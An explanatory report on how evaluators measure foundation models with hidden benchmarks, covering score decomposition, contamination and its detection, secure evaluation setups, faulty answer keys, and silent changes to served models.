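# Measuring what a foundation model can already do when the test is hidden and the models keep changing

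## What a score on a hidden test measures

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on a broad body of text, images or code and that others use for many purposes, from answering medical questions to writing software. Evaluators, who may work for a government institute, a prospective buyer or an independent research group, test these models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Published benchmarks become less reliable over time because their questions get into the data on which developers train later models, and a model that was trained on a question may repeat the answer instead of working it out. Many evaluators therefore use hidden benchmarks, whose questions or answers they withhold from developers and the public.

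Suppose an evaluator has a secret test of a hundred questions and a score on it for last month's model. The developer released a replacement this week, and a client wants to know how much more it can do. Nobody may practise on the questions, and outsiders cannot check them. Another replacement will probably arrive within weeks, so there is little time to find out why the new score differs from the old one.

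That timetable is realistic for 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers the releases of Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI), three versions of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) from 8 to 16 July. By 17 July, four of the ten highest-scoring models on the firm's Intelligence Index were less than ten days old. In November, the firm covered new models from OpenAI, Google and Thinking Machines within four days.

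Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from over 50 benchmarks into one Capabilities Index and has calculated how long each leading model stayed at the top. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, and some of those rises are within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen several of the leads. This matters less to an evaluator, because a model's score goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, whether or not the replacement is measurably better.

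### The parts of a score

A test score measures a model together with the software that runs it and the grader that marks its answers. The software, called the harness or scaffold, puts each question to the model and collects the answer. It includes the prompt, any tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, the handling of memory over a long task, and the limits on time and length. The grader may be a program, a second model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, explains that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. The grader also affects the score. In a flight-booking task that the guide describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and a better solution for the customer, but failed the task as written.

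A score therefore describes a combination of six things: the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed), the system that serves them to users, the settings, the harness, the questions and the grader. Careful publishers name some of these in the label. Artificial Analysis lists one coding agent as "Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) in Claude Code". "Max" is the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses to reason before it answers. "With fallback" means that some requests may have gone to a different, usually weaker, model. Claude Code is the harness.

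One can write the result as a simple sum:

*Score = baseline capability − elicitation shortfall + contamination gain − question difficulty + serving effects + chance*

Baseline capability is what the model can do without further training, given a stated amount of effort to draw it out. In the sum, it is the percentage the model would score on questions of some reference difficulty if that effort were used well. Elicitation is the search for prompts, settings, tools and, where the rules allow, fine-tuning (a little extra training) that bring out the model's best performance. The shortfall is the performance that the evaluator's search missed. Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. Question difficulty is how much harder this set is than the reference set. It also includes the effect of a grader that rejects right answers, since that lowers the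 score in the same way.

Serving effects cover whatever the provider's systems do between the weights and the answer, such as cutting off long responses or running a compressed copy of the model. Chance covers which questions the evaluator happened to choose and the model's own variability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that answers vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

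The sum is only a way of accounting for the score, and its terms are not really independent. A better harness helps weak models more than strong ones, and no gain can raise a score above 100%. But the sum is good enough to show the evaluator's difficulty. Suppose the old model scored 52% on the hundred questions and the replacement scores 62%. The first row of the table gives an invented breakdown of the old score, and each of the remaining rows changes one term by ten points.

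| | Baseline capability | Elicitation shortfall | Contamination gain | Question difficulty | Serving effects | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −10 | −4 | **52** |
| Replacement is more capable | **92** | 12 | 0 | 4 | −10 | −4 | **62** |
| Prompt happens to suit it better | 82 | **2** | 0 | 4 | −10 | −4 | **62** |
| Developer trained on leaked questions | 82 | 12 | **10** | 4 | −10 | −4 | **62** |
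| Evaluator switched to an easier set | 82 | 12 | 0 | **−6** | −10 | −4 | **62** |
| Provider stopped cutting off long answers | 82 | 12 | 0 | 4 | **0** | −4 | **62** |
| Luck | 82 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −10 | **6** | **62** |

The evaluator sees only the last column. In five of the six cases the replacement has the same baseline capability as the model it replaced, so a report that the new model "can do more" would be wrong. On a hundred questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so luck could easily lower one score by four points and raise the next by six. Epoch AI reports in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on a well-known programming test by up to 11%.

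The same newsletter gives a case in which nobody could tell which term explained a difference in scores. Four widely used software packages use four different wordings for the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much, so the six-point range might have come from the prompts or from chance.

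Misattribution also happens to people who know their tools well. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test of database queries on which a newer model appeared to have improved. The newer model had started capping the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. In terms of the sum, the older model's score had been lowered by an elicitation shortfall that the newer model avoided by accident. The account is second-hand and gives no scores, but the mechanism is specific enough to be worth looking for.

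Sometimes one term is large enough to see in the scores. The programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, and twenty problems is a small sample, but neither fact explains a drop from ten to zero, and contamination is by far the most likely explanation. Differences between current models are rarely that large. In mid-July, the best models from six companies scored between 51 and 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. That index averages many tests, so it is steadier than a single test of a hundred questions. An evaluator trying to reproduce its ranking on one hidden test would be looking for gaps smaller than the error in the table.

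### Baseline capability and as-served performance

For some purposes, part of what the sum treats as error is what we want to measure. As-served performance is what a user gets from the deployed system with its default settings, filters and routing. Suppose the old model's score in the table came from a run on the defaults. Its baseline capability is 82, and its as-served performance, on questions of reference difficulty and leaving luck aside, is 60. Both figures are correct. They differ because a user on the defaults loses the 12 points that better elicitation would have recovered and another 10 points in serving.

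Someone who assesses the risk of misuse mostly needs the baseline. A determined attacker will also look for better prompts, and a test on default settings can make a dangerous model look harmless. Refusals are especially misleading because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether they ran a model with its safeguards on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. Turning safeguards off makes sense when testing what someone could do after getting past the filters, but they should stay on when testing whether the product on sale helps an attacker.

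A buyer needs to know how a model performs as served, in the version and at the settings they will pay for. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists procurement among the decisions that evaluations should inform. For customer-facing applications, the International Network recommends prompts, interactions and tasks close to those of real use. The buyer also cares about consistency, and so wants to know how often an agent succeeds on every attempt, whereas a risk assessor may well want to know how often it succeeds at least once. An agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts will succeed on all of three independent attempts about 42% of the time, and on at least one of them about 98% of the time. Anthropic recommends measuring success on at least one attempt for tools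 where one success is enough, and success on every attempt for agents that must work every time.

Forecasters who extrapolate from one model to the next need baseline capability measured with the same amount of effort each time. Otherwise, an evaluator's improvement at elicitation will look like progress in the models. Epoch AI suggests using a standard harness to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out how far the best systems can go. But with a standard harness, one prompt may suit one model and hinder another. To address this, the International Network says evaluators should always mark answers by the same rules, but may vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to see each model at its best. A forecaster would therefore keep the hours and computation used for elicitation constant and let the wording of the prompt vary.

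### Kinds of hidden test

Hidden tests differ in how much they hide. In the mildest form, the evaluator publishes the questions but withholds the answers. Models then cannot copy the answer key, but a developer can still work out the answers and train on them. A semi-private test is kept from the public, but the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's servers to test a model that outsiders can reach only through an API, the interface through which their programs send it requests. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that providers may log the questions they receive.

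A fully private test stays on machines that the evaluator controls, so it requires either a model with public weights or a developer willing to hand over its software. Encrypted tests are meant to give similar protection without the handover. They use cryptography or sealed hardware to let the model process questions that its owner cannot read, without revealing the weights to the evaluator.

Other evaluators assume that questions will leak and try to make memorised answers useless. Some reword or obfuscate known questions, while others generate new questions and answers for each run, from templates or by adding noise. A rotating benchmark replaces its questions on a schedule, or whenever the evaluator suspects a leak. Chatbot Arena in effect rotates its questions with every visitor, because members of the public type in their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

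Using fresh questions for each test keeps the effect of contamination small, but difficulty varies because no two sets are equally hard. A fixed private set keeps difficulty constant, so an old model and its replacement can be compared fairly as long as the questions stay secret. Once they leak, the later model gains an advantage that nobody can detect from the score.

### Hidden content, published design

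When a test is secret, readers also have to take a great deal on trust. To limit this, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the procedure for combining the marks into one score. The design is the account of what the test should measure, together with the evidence that the scores do measure it.

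The paper's case for hiding test content draws on economic models of people who adapt to how they are judged. One result is that judging must include some randomness if decisions are to be accurate without people wasting effort on gaming. A hidden, changing test supplies that randomness. Another result is that people who do not know how much each measure will count have reason to spread their effort across all of them. These results support hidden tests only by analogy, and the paper also cites work on a "price of opacity", in which a hidden rule leads to less accurate decisions, particularly when the judge does not know what people believe about the rule.

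Unless a hidden test's design is published, outsiders can't tell whether a test of "general intelligence" mostly tests programming, or whether an evaluator with clients among the developers has biased it. Truong and colleagues raise the second concern about Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on private test sets.

They are less clear about scoring. Their definition includes the scoring rules in the content they would hide, yet elsewhere they ask evaluators to publish scoring criteria. They also argue that aggregation and reporting should be secret, citing Chatbot Arena, where Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest. A requirement to report every version tested would have prevented that, but a secret formula would not have. Evaluators have good reason to publish at least the required answer format, because otherwise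 a model loses marks when it gives a correct answer in the wrong format.

Two older testing programmes come closest to what Truong and colleagues recommend. The College Board, which runs the SAT used in US university admissions, keeps live questions confidential and supervises its exams. It publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades in different demographic groups. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, NIST runs companies' algorithms on images the companies have never seen, and often keeps the images secret even after publishing the results. It publishes its protocols, error measures and analyses of demographic bias, but Truong and colleagues still rate the openness of the design as only moderate. NIST has since extended the approach with a new programme called AITE, which will test AI models on blind data, starting with models that handle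 both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Neither precedent fully applies to evaluating foundation models. NIST could keep its images to itself because companies brought their software to NIST, but the developers of most leading models offer only an API. The College Board relies on candidates forgetting most of what they read and having limited means of passing it on, whereas a developer's server receives every question in full and can store it indefinitely.

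## Guarding a hidden test and checking that it is sound

A hidden test usually starts to leak the first time somebody uses it, because testing a model through an API gives its developer every question. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), the Microsoft Research paper that introduced private benchmarking, cites a review that checked published research for this problem. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because they used the models under terms that did not rule out training on users' inputs. They sent about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI could have trained on these items, but nobody outside the company can say how many it used.

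The easiest safeguard is a contract in which the provider agrees not to keep the questions or train on them. But an outsider can't check that the provider complies, and Rajore and colleagues point out that even an honest developer may struggle to pick test questions out of its logs. A canary string helps developers find them. The evaluator puts this unusual sequence of characters in every file of the test, so that a developer can search its training data for the string and delete whatever contains it. This works only if the developer searches and the string stays attached to the question. The evaluator should also keep the string out of the prompt, where it would reveal that the request is a test.

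Evaluators who use a commercial model to mark answers also send its provider part of the answer key. For example, Artificial Analysis marks AA-Briefcase, a hidden test of long office projects, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The prompt for each check contains the task, the marking criterion and the submitted work. The firm always sends a given criterion to the same model to keep results comparable, which also means that no single model receives the whole marking scheme. Marking with an open model on the evaluator's own machines would avoid sending out the answer key, but might be less accurate.

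Agents with web access can leak questions too. An agent may paste part of a task into a search engine or upload a file to an outside service, and it may also find the answer online. For AA-Briefcase, the firm gives the agent a computer with no internet connection and only the supplied files. The score then leaves out whatever the model could have done with a browser, which matters a great deal if the evaluator wants to know how well the model does research. Cutting the connection also doesn't keep the questions from the developer, because the model still runs on the developer's servers and receives whatever the agent reads through the API.

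Question writers, reviewers, hosting companies and funders may all need access to some of the test, and a funder may also be a developer whose models the evaluator will rank. The evaluator can give each party only the part it needs and keep back a portion that no funder or contractor ever sees. If the parties hold different parts, a model's unusual success on one part also suggests where the leak was. But holding back fifty questions from a test of a hundred gives a less precise score than using all of them, and a funder may not want to pay for questions it can't read. The evaluator can publish who owns the questions and who has had access to them without revealing any of the test.

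A developer can also gain an advantage without seeing the test by paying the same experts to write similar questions for training. Truong and colleagues worry about Scale AI partly for this reason. An evaluator can ask its writers not to sell similar work for a year or two, but in a narrow field only a few dozen people may be able to write the questions, and they will charge a lot for exclusivity.

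Once questions have leaked, the remaining safeguard is to retire them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed public questions and questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and added new ones. Retiring questions discards expert work and changes the test's difficulty, so old and new scores must be linked on a common scale before they are compared.

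### Running a model where nobody can read the questions

Rajore and colleagues describe five ways to run a private test, which differ in whom the parties have to trust. An evaluator who uses an API has to trust the developer with the questions. If the evaluator runs an open model on its own machines, everyone else has to trust the evaluator to report the result honestly. A neutral third party can take both the model and the test if both sides trust it.

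The remaining two arrangements are meant to make such trust unnecessary. In a trusted execution environment, a processor with sealed memory receives the encrypted model and questions, decrypts them inside and releases only the results. Even the company that owns the machine cannot read the contents. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator each keep their own data, and their computers exchange scrambled messages to calculate the scores. Each side learns only the scores, although both must know the model's architecture, and the fastest systems assume that both sides run the agreed software faithfully.

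Secure computation is far slower than sealed hardware. The researchers timed Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on a word-prediction test of 5,153 items. An ordinary machine took 0.053 seconds per item, and sealed hardware added about 1%. Secure computation took 12.3 seconds per item. At that rate the whole test would take about 17.5 hours instead of under five minutes, and the two computers would exchange roughly 199,000 gigabytes. The timings used samples of a hundred tokens (word fragments), but Artificial Analysis allows up to 16,384 tokens per answer even for models without a reasoning mode. Even if time grew only in proportion to length, one answer of that length would take over half an hour, from a model much smaller than the current leaders.

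Sealed hardware is therefore the practical choice. The main difficulty is getting the developer to agree, because it has to load its weights onto a machine it doesn't control. The evaluator also gets the model without the provider's usual filters and routing unless the developer supplies them, so this setup is better for testing the model's baseline capability than for testing the service users get.

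### Estimating how much a leak has raised a score

An evaluator may not notice that a safeguard has failed, so it also needs a way to detect contamination from the scores. One way is to write a parallel form, which is a second set of questions to the same specification, and keep it away from everyone until the day of the comparison. Suppose a suspect model scores 70% on the exposed questions and 55% on the fresh ones. Some of that 15-point gap may come from harder questions. To find out how much, the evaluator gives both sets to a model that cannot have seen the exposed questions. If that model scores 52% and 43%, the fresh set is about nine points harder, and the estimate is:

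*Contamination gain = (70 − 55) − (52 − 43) = 6 points*

With a hundred questions in each set, the four standard errors of about five points combine to about ten if the percentages are independent. The actual error is somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, but a gain of six points would still be indistinguishable from no gain.

A model released before the test began may have been updated since, so the safest clean model is a copy of an open model that the evaluator downloaded before sending any questions out. Such models tend to be older and weaker, and harder questions may lower a weak model's score by more or less than a strong model's, so it helps to use several clean models and give most weight to those that score close to the suspect model.

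An evaluator can avoid much of this by writing two hundred questions at the start and splitting them at random into halves. The halves will be equally hard on average, and the evaluator can use one and lock the other away. Neither method will catch a developer that bought similar questions from the same experts, because its model will do unusually well on both halves. The evaluator needs new questions from different writers to detect that.

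Researchers have contaminated models on purpose to get some idea of how much this can raise scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that contained between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the score, but at around a hundred copies it jumped to its highest level. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank sharply when they made the models' choice of words more random, since one wrong word can disrupt a memorised solution.

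A hidden question that leaks through an API log might enter the training data only a few times, so the result for ten copies is mildly reassuring. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. A developer that deliberately trains on leaked questions can also repeat them as often as it likes.

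*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) studied contamination in larger models and at a later stage of training. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task offers four possible values for one setting, and only a private list shows which is right, so a model that has not seen the list should score 25%. Singh gave Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B a little extra training on the list. For each language, one copy of each model trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and a second copy trained on the other half. Singh could therefore compare a copy that had seen an answer with one that had not on the same task, so the task's difficulty could not explain any difference between them.

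| Model and language | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain (points) | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming tables or fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

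All of these gains are statistically clear, but their size depends heavily on the setup. A model that remembered the whole list would have gained 75 points. Singh repeated each answer 32 times in each of two formats, then scaled down the effect of the extra training by a preset amount when running the trained copies. A different scale would probably have given different gains. Singh also says that the experiment does not estimate the effect of contamination that happens naturally on the web, so the table's average gain of six points can't be used to correct a suspect score.

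The two experiments gave different results for rewording, probably because the models had memorised different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce a whole solution, whereas the model in LeakScale needed only one fact, which was still correct after the rewording. A contaminated model may therefore still have an advantage on a reworded copy of an exposed test, and an evaluator who uses such a copy as the fresh form could badly underestimate the leak.

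### Leaked questions in released models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often developers' own training data contain test questions, which deliberate experiments don't show. The tests, run in November 2026, used four base models, which are models as they stand before developers train them to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a public benchmark, and let it continue writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the correct answer, and none of this had been in the prompt.

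Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling in one of the problems. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80% of GSM8K (school maths problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. It is hard to explain as many matches as ERNIE's by coincidence, but a model that reproduces nothing may still have seen the test.

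To estimate the effect on scores, Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 and 1.3. This correction is very harsh, because a model could have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. These figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly, and about 86% of the rest. Either ERNIE could solve most of these problems without help, or it had also seen the ones it didn't recite, and only testing it on new problems would show which.

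The same researchers found signs of leakage in a finished model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, while following up a report from R40 Research that had not been peer reviewed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, programs check the agent's result against rules that the agent doesn't see. One task asks for a piece of four-part harmony without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the checking program used. During normal work, Kimi stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but Kimi is unlikely to have guessed all four vocal ranges correctly.

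Their third comparison shows why a clean model is needed. On 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% after changes to the requirements or the starting code, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. No clean model took both versions, so the drops could come from familiarity with the original tasks, from the changed tasks being harder, or from both. If the changes made the tasks 13.3 points harder, familiarity added nothing to DeepSeek's original score and 2.5 points to Kimi's. If the changes made them no harder, familiarity added 13.3 points and 15.8 points.

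### Two falling scores on the Intelligence Index

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 on the previous version, 4.3, to 46 on the new one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 45 to 32. The top score was 58 on both versions. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, concluded that the new version had removed points that models had gained by optimising for public questions. That may partly explain the lower scores, but the drop isn't enough to confirm it, because most of the index changed at the same time.

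| Test | Weight in version 5 | Compared with version 4.3 | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Kept | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Kept | No |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Kept | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Kept | No |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Revised | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Revised | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Revised | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | New | Yes |
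| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | New | No |

Tests that Artificial Analysis kept make up only 35% of the new index, and the firm dropped three others. The private share of the index changed less than the questions did. It was already 40% when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 in September, and version 4.3 then added AutomationBench, which has a private test set.

Difficulty alone could explain much of the fall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result of any model with released weights. If FrontierCode had replaced a test of equal weight on which DeepSeek scored 60%, the index would have dropped by 0.15 × (60 − 28), or 4.8 points, without any contamination. The model may also have changed. The new score is for the version labelled 1017, and if the score of 45 came from an earlier version, the comparison is between two different models.

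The individual results don't fit the secrecy explanation especially well either. IT之家 found the widest gaps between Kimi and the leaders on two tests that aren't private. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode, which is private, Kimi scored 25.5%, almost level with the 25.7% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Models may well have trained on the tests that Artificial Analysis removed, and these results don't rule that out.

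The fall could even hide contamination. Kimi leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, and it appeared to reproduce that test's hidden rules. The firm kept the test in the index, so any points Kimi gained from leaked rules would have raised its score on both versions.

To isolate the effect of contamination, Artificial Analysis would have to keep the model version, settings, harness, grader and weights the same, and change only whether the developer could have seen the questions. It may already have suitable questions, since AA-Omniscience had both public and hidden ones, and AutomationBench has 657 held-out tasks alongside its public repository. Within one of these tests, it could estimate the effect by taking a model's drop in score from the public to the hidden questions and subtracting the drop for models that finished training before the public questions came out.

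### Finding errors in a hidden answer key

A secret test can still give wrong scores if its answer key or grader is wrong. On a public test, anyone who disagrees with an answer can say so. While working with MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70% in a widely used EleutherAI software package, because the grader was rejecting correct answers. They fixed the fault with the package's developers and warned that scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

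Outsiders can't check a hidden test for errors. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of advanced mathematics problems, in 2026, it found errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect model would have scored 58%. Two models that truly solved 80% and 90% of the problems would have scored about 46% and 52%, shrinking the gap between them from 10 points to about 6. The real effect was presumably smaller, because an error in a problem doesn't always change the mark, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how much smaller.

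The evaluator can do some checks without outside help. It can run its reference answers through the grader, which would have caught the fault in EleutherAI's package straight away. A second expert can solve each problem without seeing the answer key. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should recheck the question. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key on a question that isn't multiple choice, the key has probably leaked.

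Rajore and colleagues suggest that an independent auditor inspect a random sample of questions. If at least 5% of a large test is faulty, the chance that a hundred random questions all turn out sound is at most 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Before the auditor chooses the sample, the owner hands over a cryptographic commitment to every question, which keeps the question hidden but prevents the owner from swapping in a better one later. The owner then reveals only the chosen questions. The owner could still use a different test on the models afterwards, so it also has to prove that the test it ran is the one it committed to. Sealed hardware can check this directly.

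An audit of this kind can easily expose a very bad test. If 42% of the questions have errors, a random sample of ten would contain no faulty questions less than 1% of the time. Confirming that a test is good takes far more reading. If five questions in a test of a hundred are faulty, the auditor has to read 45 questions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, so the owner has to disclose almost half of the test. The auditor also has to recognise a faulty question, which may take as much expertise as writing it did.

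Releasing a sample exposes fewer questions than releasing the whole test. Artificial Analysis has published a small set of AA-Briefcase tasks along with its prompts and harness, so outsiders can judge whether the instructions are clear and the marking is sensible. They learn less about the hidden tasks, particularly if the owner picked the best ones to publish. A random sample would be more informative, and results on it could later be compared with results on the hidden tasks to check for contamination.

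The most thorough remedy is to retire the test and publish all of it, with the answer key. Outsiders can then check every answer in the key, but clients will already have acted on the scores, and the evaluator will have to pay for a replacement test. The evaluator should keep every model's answers from the start so that it can mark them again if somebody finds a mistake.

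## Establishing which model answered

Saved answers are only useful if the evaluator knows which system produced them. An API request names a model, such as "gpt-5", and the provider states in the reply which model wrote it. Outsiders have no direct way to check that statement, and a provider can change the system a great deal without changing its name.

### What can change under one name

The provider may change the weights, either by training the model further or by replacing it with a smaller imitation. It may also store the same weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and can make it less accurate. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts both as changes to the model and points out that many other changes happen in the system around it. The provider can rewrite the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the model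 reads before the user's request. It can also lower the default effort setting, tighten the filters that block risky requests, or change the routing rules that decide which server or model handles each request. The chatbot and the API may also differ on the same day.

In the sum from the first section, new weights change baseline capability, and most other changes count as serving effects. A lower default effort setting increases the elicitation shortfall for anyone who tests with the defaults. Any of these changes is a silent update if the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and a date, so a new filter can be a silent update even when the weights stay the same.

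An evaluator can rule out some of these changes by using a snapshot name, which denotes one fixed version of a model, instead of an alias, whose underlying model the provider may replace. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek announced them, but a score labelled only "deepseek-chat" could still belong to any of the ten. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model. Even a snapshot name may fix only the weights, leaving the provider free to change the filters and routing.

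### What providers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of what nine developers with public APIs tell outsiders about these changes. They scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Exposes dated or versioned model names | 9 |
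| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a name that users can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list matching aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider tie a published evaluation to the system now running | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't match those names to snapshots. Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it evaluated, but it gets partial credit because some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

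A single rater scored the developers and a co-author checked the evidence, so a count of five might well be four or six with a different rater. The zero is more reliable, since the researchers searched for counterexamples. But their standard was also very strict, since a developer would have to show that its weights, system prompt and filters all match the ones it evaluated. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, comes closest. It labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes if they do. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

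A second audit, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reached the same conclusion. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and finds none that lets a reader trace a safety evaluation to the running system. It also reports small experiments in which behaviour varied with the language of the request, between hosts of DeepSeek V3, and over 30 days. Without a documented link to a particular version, nobody outside the providers could tell what caused the variation.

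Terms of service may restrict evaluators who investigate for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using the service to compete with them, which could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's API access, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a government institute or a university. A consultancy that also builds models has more reason to worry. Written permission would settle the matter, but asking for it would warn the provider that a test is coming.

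### Three cases at Anthropic

The best-documented cases all come from Anthropic, because it has published unusually detailed accounts of its own faults. These cases aren't evidence that its service is less stable than its competitors'.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the model gave worse answers. From 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sharply increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two evaluators who tested "Sonnet 4" in the same hour could therefore have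 received answers of quite different quality.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside evaluator's score might not have changed much either. That is reassuring if only the score matters, but it also means that a steady benchmark score is poor evidence that nothing has changed.

The second case concerns Claude Code, the harness in which many evaluators test Claude on programming. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made it worse in spring 2026:

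| Change to Claude Code | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic later found that the instruction to keep answers short caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of the changes affected the API. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 1 March and again on 1 April would have tested the same model at two effort settings, and more reasoning generally improves answers. In March and April, only Claude Code tests run before 4 March, between 10 and 16 April, or after 20 April avoided all three changes.

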